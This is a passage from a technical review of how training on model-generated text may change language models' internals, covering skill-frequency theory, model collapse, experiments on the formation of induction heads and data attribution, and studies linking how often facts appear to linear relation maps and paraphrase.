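The case for change rests mostly on that rarer content. Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting text breaks down into discrete skills, which they call quanta. One might retrieve a fact and another might continue a numbered list, and a model either has a given skill or lacks it. Training acquires the most used skills first, and a prediction calls on the $k$-th most used skill with probability

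$$p_k\;\propto\;k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount when a prediction depends on it, the loss of a model with the first $n$ skills exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The average loss can then fall smoothly as models grow, even though models acquire each skill suddenly.

The evidence for this is good in toy settings but thin for language. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss declined smoothly. For language, they used the Pythia models and estimated $\alpha\approx 0.083$ from the loss, after excluding the largest model, which didn't fit the trend. Skill frequencies should then fall as $k^{-1.083}$, close to 1/rank. To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest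 Pythia model predicts well and grouped them by how similarly training on each one would change the model's parameters. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, and the method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

Researchers also disagree about the order in which models learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists rival accounts in which some skills are prerequisites for others. If they are, losing one rare skill could also keep the student from learning skills that build on it, whereas in the quantization model each skill is learned independently.

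The arithmetic of the model still shows how much a student could lose without much effect on its average performance. Suppose there are a million skills, used in proportion to 1/rank, and the teacher's text never uses any beyond rank 100,000. The total weight of the first $n$ ranks is about $\ln n+0.577$, so the share of uses that disappears is

$$1-\frac{\ln 10^{5}+0.577}{\ln 10^{6}+0.577}\approx 1-\frac{12.09}{14.39}\approx 0.16.$$

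The student loses 90% of the skills, but those skills account for only 16% of uses. If the exponent is 1.083, as in Pythia, instead of 1, they account for about 9%. A benchmark built from common material might not detect the change at all, but a researcher cataloguing features could find most of them missing.

Training the student on more truncated text wouldn't teach it the missing skills. In the quantization model, a student learns a skill once it has seen some threshold number of examples. A trillion tokens of the full distribution, with one skill per token, would contain about 70,000 examples of even the rarest of the million skills, but a truncated corpus of any size would contain none.

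### How generation cuts the tail

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explains why a teacher's text would be truncated. Developers often use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely next tokens whose probabilities add up to about $p$. They may also lower the temperature, a number $\tau$ that divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities. If the probability of the item at rank $k$ was proportional to $k^{-\beta}$, it then becomes proportional to $k^{-\beta/\tau}$. (The paper's text says that temperatures above 1 thin the tail, but its formula implies the reverse.) Under a 1/rank law, the item at rank 100,000 is 100,000 times rarer than the most common one, and at a temperature of 0.9 it becomes about 360,000 times rarer. Even if a developer uses neither setting, the teacher's text is truncated because the teacher learned from a finite sample.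 Its $T_0$ training examples include items only down to a rank of about $T_0^{1/\beta}$, and it can't pass on the others.

Dohmatob and colleagues work out the effect on a very simple student, which answers correctly on any item it has seen and fails on every other. Trained on $T$ examples from a distribution cut at rank $k$, it has a test error on the original distribution of the order of

$$T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}+k^{-(\beta-1)}.$$

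More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With $\beta=3/2$ and a cutoff at rank 1,000, the error levels off at around 3% after roughly 32,000 examples.

They tested this on a transformer that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Such a model learns new divisors in bursts, so each burst is a natural example of a skill. They trained one model on 300 million examples, then trained a second model only on the first one's answers. The second model never acquired some of the abilities that a model trained on correct answers had. They also fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on passages whose last 32 tokens were written by an earlier copy of the model, and each generation gained less from additional data than the one before.

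Mixing in a random 2% of the original text greatly reduced the damage. Similarly, the theory for the simple student predicts that if a share $\pi$ of the data is real, the error stays on its plateau until $T$ reaches about $k^{\beta}/\pi$, then starts to fall again. With 2% real data, the plateau ends at about 50 times the amount of data needed to reach it. The prediction holds only loosely for text, since the exact result requires tasks with a single right answer.

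This theory does not match how developers make synthetic corpora, because it deletes items from one overall ranking, whereas top-p sampling deletes tokens that are unlikely in their context. The name of a small town is rare overall, but it is very likely when the teacher is rewriting a page about that town. Rephrasing should therefore preserve many of the rare subjects, because the source pages supply them. In text generated from scratch, the range of subjects depends on the range of the prompts. This would help explain why the synthetic texts of Kang and colleagues, which all started from web pages, kept most of the range of tokens.

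### Model collapse and its critics

A teacher may itself have learned from generated text. Researchers use the name "model collapse" for the decline that can follow when each model trains on the output of the one before, and the standard illustration is a bell curve. Draw $M$ samples from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw $M$ samples from that, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean $\bar{x}$. The sample always lies a little closer to $\bar{x}$ than to the true mean, and the expected squared gap between the two means is $\sigma^2/M$. So

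$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\sigma^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{M}=\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right),$$

and after $t$ generations the expected variance is $\sigma^2(1-1/M)^t$. With 100 samples per generation, only about 37% of it remains after 100 generations.

Collapse can still happen when the variance estimate is unbiased. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) studies a version with a known mean, in which the expected variance stays constant. But the probability that the variance has shrunk below any given level tends to one. A few runs with exploding variance keep the average constant while nearly all the others shrink towards a single point.

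These results assume that each generation throws away all earlier data. Xu and colleagues report that Gerstgrasser and others have shown, for linear regression, that keeping the earlier data controls the error. The calculation is short if one estimates only the mean of a distribution with variance 1. When each generation replaces the last, every round adds an error of variance $1/M$, and the total grows without limit. When the new samples join a growing pool that includes the original ones, round $t$ can move the estimate only $1/t$ as far, so the total is

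$$\frac{1}{M}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{6M}\approx\frac{1.64}{M},$$

no matter how many rounds follow. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves a related result for a much wider class of distributions. Training purely on the previous model's samples ends in a model with a single possible output. If any fixed share of fresh real data enters at every round, however small, the samples remain correct on average and are only noisier than real ones. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, likewise finds for regression and normal distributions that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data stay in the pool.

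Part of the disagreement about collapse is over what the word means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions across 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, loss of variety and the appearance of invented content. Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. It showed an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, and one team counted any increase as collapse while the other counted only unlimited growth. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic forms depend on deleting all previous data, which developers don't do, and that the loss of rare content remains a real threat. Their paper openly argues for a position, but mathematical results on accumulating data support it.

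The definition of model collapse that matters most for interpretability is the loss of rare content, which can happen to a student model in a single generation. The shrinking bell curve is a poor guide to that loss. With a million samples, the curve loses only a millionth of its variance in one generation, whereas the sampling settings and the choice of prompts can remove far more in one pass.

### Larger students and mismatched teachers

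*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) suggests that larger students would not overcome a teacher's errors. In its model, real and synthetic examples have the same inputs, but the rule that labels the synthetic ones differs from the true rule by a vector $\delta$. If a share $p$ of a randomly mixed training set is synthetic, the error on real data never falls below a floor proportional to $p^2$ times the size of the mismatch, however many examples the student trains on. Going from 40% synthetic to 90% raises the floor about fivefold.

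The floor also rises with the size of the student. For a student with $D$ parameters, it is proportional to $p^2(1-D^{1-b})$, where $b>1$ measures how simple the mismatch is. A small student can represent only part of the difference between the two rules, while a larger one can learn more of the teacher's errors. The larger student still fits the real signal better, so it isn't necessarily worse overall. The floor disappears if the student trains on all the synthetic examples before the real ones.

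Li and Zou also trained small language models on encyclopedia text, with DistilGPT-2, a small open model, as the teacher. They compared students of 16, 30 and 51 million parameters trained on 90% synthetic text with matched students trained only on human text. At small and intermediate amounts of training, the synthetic text raised the loss on human text more for the larger students. The result agrees with what Kang and colleagues saw in models of up to 3 billion parameters, but Li and Zou's models are tiny, and the teacher sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which makes its text unusually erratic. When they lowered the temperature to 0.9 and used the synthetic text only for a first stage, it helped. Neither team examined its models' internals. If larger students absorb more of their teacher's peculiarities, small experiments will tend to underestimate how far the internals of large models diverge.

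### Predictions for circuits and features

Common circuits should still form in models trained on synthetic data. A mechanism like the induction head is useful so often that no plausible truncation of the data would remove the need for it, though it could form later. In the quantization model, the number of training steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to $1/p_k$, so a corpus with half as many opportunities to copy should roughly double the time induction heads take to form. That delay is trivial in a corpus of trillions of tokens, and the finished model should contain them. A student that used its context well but had no induction heads would be strong evidence against this argument.

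The rarer something is in the synthetic corpus, the more likely a student model should be to lack a feature for it, however common it is in human writing. The quantization model doesn't specify the frequency threshold for learning a feature, though later experiments have measured some thresholds for facts. Below the threshold, a student might have a broad feature for Danish towns but none for a particular town. Fewer features should be lost with rephrased text than with text generated from scratch, and adding a few percent of human text should restore some of them if it covers what is missing.

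A student trained on synthetic data should learn features for its teacher's style that would be of little use to a model trained on human text. For example, a student trained on Qwen 3's math rewrites should learn the "Problem:" opening early, because it is among the most useful things to learn. A feature dictionary fitted on a human-text model would probably lack an entry for it. Larger students should have more of these style features, if Li and Zou's result carries over. The features should also depend on the teacher. If two students are trained on the same source pages rewritten by different models, they should share most of their subject-matter features and differ mainly in their style features.

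## Experiments that alter the training data and track circuits

If induction heads form on almost any realistic text, changing the training data should do little more than delay them. Several teams have tested this by varying the data and measuring the heads as they form. They compared filtered web text with sequences generated by programs and grammars. None of them tested prose written by a language model, so their results apply to such prose only as far as its statistics match those of their data.

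Aoyama and colleagues describe an early study of this kind, in which Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained models on sequences of images and labels. A model could label a new image by using the examples earlier in the sequence or what its weights had stored about the class. Training on "bursty" sequences, in which similar items cluster together, made models rely more on the examples and store less about classes in their weights. When class frequencies followed Zipf's law, models learned to use both the examples and their weights. Burstiness combines how often an item recurs with how consistently the same thing follows it, and Aoyama and colleagues separated these two properties for text.

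### The timing of induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues mostly trained a 50-million-parameter model with two layers of eight heads, using a billion tokens of English web text from a corpus called CC-100. They added models of 125 and 350 million parameters, and published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. For each run they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the moment when induction heads start to form. Across 35 models, the number of updates before that moment was roughly

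$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context length. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Its predictions, converted to tokens, correlate with the observed values at 0.986. Larger batches bring the heads forward in updates but delay them in tokens, because each update uses more text.

The formula has no term for the content of the data, so it could serve as a baseline for a model trained on synthetic text. To test the effect of content, Aoyama and colleagues cut web text into chunks as long as the model's context and controlled the share of chunks that contained a repeated bigram. A repeated bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens that occurs again in the same chunk. With fewer such chunks, the prefix-matching score climbed more slowly and peaked lower. When only 30% of chunks contained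 a repeat, no induction heads formed. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer didn't form them either, and over 95% of chunks that short have no repeated bigram.

These runs don't fit the quantization model well, which predicts a delay proportional to the lost opportunities to copy. Heads tended to appear earlier in runs with more repetition, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant ($\rho=-0.64$, $p=0.12$). Repetition had a clear effect only on how steeply the score rose afterwards.

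### Frequency and reliability

Sorting chunks by whether they contain a repeat treats a chunk with one repeated bigram like a chunk with thirty. Aoyama and colleagues therefore defined two finer measures. Frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that have already occurred in it. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that have the same successor as before. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, with $c(w)$ the count of token $w$ and $c(b)$ the count of bigram $b$,

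$$P_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0),\qquad P_B=\frac{\sum_{b}\max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0)},$$

where $P_A$ is the frequency and $P_B$ the reliability.

Their example is the ten-token sequence A B C D E F A B E F. The last four tokens have all occurred before, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. The second A precedes B and the second E precedes F, as they did the first time, but the second B precedes E instead of C, and the second F ends the sequence. Copying what followed the earlier occurrence is therefore correct for two of the four repeated tokens, and the reliability is 0.5.

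Aoyama and colleagues then trained 60 two-layer models, each on text with a different combination of frequency and reliability. They generated the text from the bigram probabilities of CC-100, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and sequences of 64, and imposed the chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence. At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed at every reliability they tried from 0.3 upwards. Heads never formed at a reliability of 0.1, whatever the frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1 has as many repeated bigrams as text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but only the second produced heads. This is probably because a head that copies is wrong nine times out of ten when the reliability is 0.1.

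A curve fitted to the 60 results puts the boundary at

$$P_B=0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}.$$

The required reliability is then about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5, about 0.37 at 0.1, and about 0.89 at 0.01.

Aoyama and colleagues also measured both values in four corpora of mostly human text. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the averages are:

| Corpus | Frequency, 64 tokens | Reliability, 64 tokens | Frequency, 2,048 tokens | Reliability, 2,048 tokens |
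|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web pages) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Dolma (mixed sources) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Comparing a corpus's averages with the boundary can wrongly predict that induction heads won't form. For CC-100 in 64-token sequences, the formula gives a minimum reliability of 0.30. The corpus averages only 0.07, but models trained on it with 64-token contexts still form induction heads. In the generated text, every token had the same chance of a reliable repeat, whereas human text probably concentrates such repeats in names, technical terms and certain kinds of document. The reliability of 64-token stretches of CC-100 has a standard deviation of 0.09, larger than its mean, so a minority of very repetitive stretches could be mostly responsible for the induction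 heads.

The structure of the vocabulary mattered only near the boundary. In further runs on artificial languages, with frequency at 0.1 and reliability at 0.3, induction heads formed only if word frequencies followed Zipf's law and words fell into categories whose members were followed by similar words. With both values at 0.9, neither property was needed, as long as each word depended on the one before. If synthetic text has fewer rare words, that alone shouldn't prevent induction heads from forming in a corpus with plenty of repetition.

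### Tracing a head back to its training samples

The researchers who studied frequency and reliability chose a statistic and then varied it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead started from an attention head and searched the corpus for the samples that produced it. They used influence functions, which estimate how a measured quantity would change if one training sample counted slightly more.

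They first pick a head by its prefix-matching score and consider only that head's own weight matrices. They then define a probe $f$, which measures how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences. The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the change in the head's weights that would increase this most quickly. Next they estimate $H$, the curvature of the training loss in those weights, because the same push moves weights further in directions where the loss is flat. Finally, they compute the gradient of the loss on each training sample $z$ and combine the three:

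$$I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

If $I(z)$ is positive, training on $z$ should strengthen the head.

The estimate rests on approximations, so Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining Pythia models of 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They worked within the part of training when the heads form. For the 14-million-parameter model, they scored 1,024,000 samples and selected the top 100,000. They then either deleted the selected samples by cancelling their updates or inserted extra copies. Deleting about 10% of samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them sped up their formation. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Previous-token heads responded in the same way to their own high-influence samples.

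Many of the most influential samples for induction heads are highly repetitive. They include LaTeX source, database records, XML files that wrap blocks of encoded data in the same tags, and strings that repeat a few meaningless characters. The top 10% of samples account for up to half of the total positive influence. Repetition doesn't fully explain this influence. Chen and colleagues built a control set with the same repeated bigrams and trigrams, and similar entropy and subject areas, but it strengthened the heads less than the selected samples did.

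Their runs also suggest a limit to the timing formula. For Pythia's batch and context size, it predicts that heads start to form after about 390 updates, but in the 14-million-parameter model the sharp rise came between updates 1,200 and 2,000. Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size, but the smallest model in their fit had 50 million parameters. Attributing late heads to synthetic data therefore requires first measuring when heads form in a human-text model of the same size.

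Deleting the influential samples also reduced the models' in-context learning. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, though they accept that hidden confounders remain possible. The result is better evidence than correlation across checkpoints, but a file full of repeated tags could also train other components that use context.

### Why one study prevented the heads and the other only delayed them

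In the runs by Chen and colleagues, induction head scores eventually converged to similar levels with or without the influential samples. The team concluded that induction heads come from the corpus as a whole and that particular samples only change how quickly they form. Aoyama and colleagues, however, prevented the heads from forming at all. These results don't conflict, because the two teams removed different amounts of repetition.

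Pythia trains on the Pile in sequences of 2,048 tokens, where frequency is about 0.72 and reliability about 0.56. Suppose every token in the deleted 10% had been a repeated token with its old successor, which is the worst case. The reliability of what remained would still be about

$$\frac{0.72\times 0.56-0.1}{0.72-0.1}\approx 0.49,$$

well above that of the other three corpora. In the run by Aoyama and colleagues that produced no heads, 70% of the chunks contained no repeated bigram, so copying never paid off in them.

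The formation of induction heads seems to depend much less on the amount of text than on how repetitive it is. Chen and colleagues cancelled the updates from a random 95% of samples during the formation period, which left the remaining text as repetitive as before, and the induction scores still rose noticeably. Aoyama and colleagues gave each model a billion tokens. In their ordinary runs with batches of 16 sequences of 64 tokens, heads began to form after about 20 million tokens, so a shortage of training is unlikely to explain the missing heads.

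The results suggest that the heads don't form below some threshold of repetitive text, and that losing such text while well above the threshold somewhat delays their formation. One could test this directly by deleting more and more high-influence samples from Pythia's corpus until the heads no longer form.

Any such check should track every head in the model. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 after an intervention while other heads grew stronger. A researcher who tracked only that head could have concluded the mechanism was disappearing. Aoyama and colleagues avoid this by reporting the best score across all heads.

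### Training on the output of programs and grammars

Chen and colleagues also made synthetic data to help the heads form sooner. They gave DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, the 2,000 samples that most influenced the 14-million-parameter model. DeepSeek-V3 extracted around 900 distinct patterns and wrote a Python program to generate text for each. Because these programs generated the training text, it is closer to procedural data than to model-written prose.

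Inserting this text raised induction scores in all four models by 10% to 16% by the end of the formation period. In the 160-million-parameter model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns taken from that model's own influential samples raised it only to 0.521. In tests on the smallest model, the program-written text worked better than natural high-influence samples in quantities of up to 50,000 samples but worse at 100,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of patterns in the program-written text. All these models still trained mainly on the Pile, so the experiment shows that generated text can help build an induction head, but not that it can do so alone.

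Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained models entirely on generated sequences. In the hierarchical data for their small-scale test, a hidden variable for the whole sequence, comparable to a document's topic, influences a hidden variable for each segment. Some tokens depend on both. A "flat" version keeps the segments and vocabulary but drops the sequence-level variable. Induction heads and function vectors, which are compact internal representations of a task that the model infers from examples in its prompt, formed with the hierarchical data but were nearly absent with the flat data.

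For a larger test, Rohweder and colleagues wrote a grammar that builds documents out of segments, sentences and phrases, and gives each document its own set of common words. A model trained on this grammar developed induction heads at around 6,000 steps, on a trajectory much like that of OLMo-1B, an open model trained on natural language. A model trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the few before it developed no induction heads. The first model's training data contained no human text, so human text isn't necessary for induction heads to form.

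Rohweder and colleagues also conclude that hierarchy is absolutely necessary for induction heads, which is too strong. Aoyama and colleagues built 60 training sets from a flat table of bigram probabilities with repetition imposed on top, and models trained on many of them developed the heads. Hierarchy probably helps because it makes the same words and pairs recur within a document. Wang and Sato (2025) give a compatible explanation in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, which is that sequences from a pure bigram model often lack the consistent repeats that induction heads need. A generated textbook chapter has both a topic and recurring terms, so it should support the heads on either account.

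Rohweder and colleagues also looked for the grammar's structure inside the model. They fitted a probe to make the distance between two words' vectors match the distance between those words in the sentence's parse tree. The probe recovered about 90% of the tree's links from layers 5 to 10, and fewer from earlier and later layers.

Other kinds of procedural data affect different parts of the model. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained tiny two-layer transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, repeating an input, removing duplicates from a list, and predicting a cellular automaton (a row of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step). They then copied all the trained weights, only the attention layers, or only the MLP blocks into a new model, left the rest random, and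 fine-tuned the model on another task.

The benefit often came from the attention layers. After a model was trained on repetition, transferring all of its weights gave 18.8% accuracy at retrieving an item from a long context, while transferring only the attention layers gave 99.0%. The trained MLP blocks apparently held something specific to repetition that interfered with retrieval. For adding numbers with their digits reversed, the MLP blocks were more useful than the attention layers. Shinnick and colleagues also combined attention layers trained on removing duplicates with MLP blocks trained on the automaton, and the hybrid did well on all four tasks in that comparison.

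These experiments show where the useful weights are but don't identify the circuits in them. Repetition trains copying directly, so the attention layers may well contain something like an induction head, but good performance after fine-tuning doesn't establish that. For sorting and language modelling, some of the benefit remained when Shinnick and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroys any circuit. In those cases, part of the benefit came from the training giving the weights a better range of sizes.

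### What a synthetic corpus would have to lack

Induction heads would fail to form only if a synthetic corpus had very few repeated bigrams within the model's context, or if repeated tokens kept being followed by different ones. Ordinary prose at ordinary context lengths has neither problem. Aoyama and colleagues note that 1,024-token stretches of natural text without a repeated bigram are very rare, if they exist at all. Generated text also repeats names and phrases. The corpora most at risk would be collections of very short items, such as single-sentence facts, if the developer also prevented the model from attending across items.

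The labels in question-and-answer templates raise both frequency and reliability, but a model that sees the same template in millions of documents can store it in its weights and predict it without using its earlier occurrences in the document. The same applies to common pairs such as "of the" in human text. Training on a repeated pair favors copying only if the pair would otherwise have been hard to predict, as with an unfamiliar surname. Two corpora could therefore have the same frequency and reliability but favor copying to different degrees. This may also be why the matched control set in the experiments by Chen and colleagues fell short.

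Aoyama and colleagues published values for only the four corpora in the table. None of these is synthetic, so the values don't show where Cosmopedia or SYNTH would fall. Finding out would require counting tokens and bigrams but no training, and a useful count would exclude bigrams that are common throughout the corpus. The tokenizer and sequence length would have to be the same for every corpus. A tokenizer with a smaller vocabulary splits more words into pieces, which usually raises the frequency.

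Even a full set of counts might not predict what happens in large models. Aoyama and colleagues trained no model larger than 350 million parameters, and Chen and colleagues retrained none larger than 160 million. Chen and colleagues also computed influence scores for induction heads in OLMo-2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. The top samples contained looser repetition, such as lists of similar phrases and tables with one row per month, much of which bigram counts would miss.

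Most features also lack an obvious data statistic, like the frequency of repeated bigrams, that a researcher can raise or lower. Chen and colleagues applied their method to two sparse-autoencoder features in the 70-million-parameter Pythia. The top samples for one were full of LaTeX formulas, and those for the other were full of line breaks. These matches between features and data are plausible, but Chen and colleagues present them as preliminary. They are based on reading the samples, without the retraining used to test the attention heads.

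## Studies of how frequency and paraphrase affect the encoding of facts

Researchers can count how often the two names in a fact, such as France and Paris, appear together in the training text. They can then compare this count with a structure inside the model, a linear map that takes the model's representation of a country to its representation of that country's capital. Text generated from scratch may mention a fact less often than web text does, while rephrasing a page ten times multiplies the mentions. The two kinds of synthetic data could therefore affect this structure in opposite ways.

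### A linear map from subject to object

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied 47 relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be the activation vector at the last token of the subject, "Miles Davis", in a middle layer. Let $o$ be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". Everything the model computes in between is a function $o=F(s,c)$, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt. This function passes through many nonlinear layers, but Hernandez and colleagues asked whether, within one relation, a matrix and a constant vector could approximate it:

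$$F(s,c)\approx \beta W s+b.$$

The matrix $W$ comes from the Jacobian of $F$, the table of derivatives that gives the change in each entry of $o$ for a small change in each entry of $s$. They computed the Jacobian $J_i$ at each of eight example subjects, with the other seven facts in the prompt as worked examples, and averaged:

$$W=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}J_i,\qquad b=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(F(s_i,c_i)-J_i s_i\big).$$

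The average Jacobian tends to underestimate the size of the change, and the factor $\beta$, which is greater than 1, corrects for this. They selected $\beta$ and the layer by search, and the rest of the map comes from the model's own derivatives. They call the map a linear relational embedding (LRE).

An LRE has two scores. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map predicts the same first token as the full model. Causality measures whether the map can be run backwards to change the model's answer. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, one takes the object vector $o'$ from a guitarist such as Cat Stevens and computes the edit

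$$\Delta s=W^{-1}(o'-o),$$

using an approximate inverse because $W$ is often close to singular. One then replaces $s$ with $s+\Delta s$, and the edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction. Causality is the share of edits that succeed.

For almost half of the relations, the map agreed with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on more than 60% of subjects. It did badly on other relations, such as companies and their chief executives, even though Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J got right. GPT-J evidently retrieves some facts in a way that a single linear map doesn't capture.

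### Frequency thresholds

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether frequency explains which relations have a good LRE. They used 24 of the 25 factual relations in the same dataset, dropping the continent of a landmark because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. For OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, they could reconstruct the training batches, so they searched about 2 trillion tokens for sequences that contained both a subject and its object. For GPT-J, they didn't have the batches, so they counted documents in its training corpus, the Pile, instead.

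The average number of times a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred correlated with its causality score at $r=0.82$, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The smallest model required the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

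Merullo and colleagues also measured the OLMo models at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations that had passed the frequency threshold by the first point were very likely to have good LREs already. This is evidence that frequency helps LREs form, rather than LREs simply appearing once a model is mature.

A model can also answer correctly without a good LRE. Given five worked examples, OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, but the relation's causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average. A model trained on synthetic text could do well on a factual benchmark while linear tools for reading or editing its facts stopped working for rarer relations.

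All this evidence is correlational, because Merullo and colleagues didn't add or remove any training text. In human writing, a fact that appears often usually also appears in many wordings and kinds of document, and this variety could matter as much as the count. A developer can separate the two with synthetic data by repeating a fact thousands of times in one template. Jiang and colleagues' theory of linear representations doesn't resolve the question either, because training on a rare fact may stop long before gradient descent converges.

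Merullo and colleagues also used the relationship in reverse, with some success, by training a regression model to estimate how often a term had appeared in the training data from its LRE scores and the language model's confidence in the right answer. For objects in relations not used to fit the regression, the estimate was within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. When the regression was fitted on OLMo-7B and applied to GPT-J, the figure was 65%, compared with 42% using confidence alone and 31% for always guessing the average. Some estimates were still far off. For the constellation Boötes, the regression predicted 974,550 occurrences, when the true count was 2,817. For co-occurrence counts, which the thresholds refer to, the estimates were little better than guessing the average.

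Such a regression would be useful for open models whose developers don't disclose their training data. But both models in the test learned mostly from human text, so a researcher would have to recalibrate the regression before trusting its estimates for a model trained on ten rewrites of every page.

### The biography experiments

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, varied how the facts were worded. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the other half.

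When trained on one biography per person, the models learned the texts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters did no better after 1,350 passes over the data. With five biographies per person, each reworded and with its sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li fitted nearly linear probes to the final layer at six positions in each biography, just before each attribute. In the model trained with one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it reached almost 100%. They concluded that the model had associated the employer with the details that came before it, such as the birth date and university. A question that gives only the person's name includes none of these details. In the model trained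 with five shuffled versions, the probes predicted all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy from the first position, before the biography had stated any of them. Probes given only the name succeeded on the same models that could answer the questions.

Both models had memorised the same facts, but a researcher looking for them in the representation of a person's name would have found them in one model and mostly missed them in the other. Whether a model stores attributes with names therefore depends on how the training text presents them, as well as on which facts it contains.

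Varying the order of the sentences helped more than varying their wording. Five biographies with different wording but the same sentence order gave 41%, while the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70%. A rephrasing prompt that keeps the order of the original page may therefore improve a model's knowledge less than one would expect from the number of rewrites.

Allen-Zhu and Li found two other ways to raise accuracy without rewriting every biography. The first was to include questions about half of the people in pretraining. Accuracy on the other half was then 86.6%, though questions made up 80% of the entries. This gives some reason to expect that rephrasing text as questions and answers affects how a model stores facts. The second way was to add 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, which raised accuracy for people with a single biography from 4.4% to 86.8%.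 Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, so the varied examples apparently have to resemble the single biographies in form.

These models were tiny, and their training data was extremely uniform. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the design and cites earlier work as evidence that small models trained this way store and use knowledge much as large ones do. That evidence supports using small models to study the mechanism, but it doesn't show that a large model trained on varied web text needs five versions of each fact.

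### Paraphrase in larger models

In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of paraphrasing documents used to train OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 36 scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports that the models hadn't been trained on, and inserted text about them at each of 100 training steps. One group of models was trained repeatedly on the original documents, and another cycled through the originals and nine paraphrases. Others were trained on the same knowledge presented as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers, which Lee and colleagues call auxiliary views. All groups received the same number of tokens about the documents.

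The benefit of paraphrase depended on the batch size. With small batches, models of 7 billion parameters or more trained on the original texts without paraphrases improved for about 20 exposures on questions requiring inference, then got sharply worse. Adding paraphrases prevented this decline and kept the models improving for about 40 exposures. At a batch size of 256, training without paraphrases worked nearly as well, probably because each update contained more unrelated text, which also limits overfitting. At 1 billion parameters, paraphrasing slightly hurt performance.

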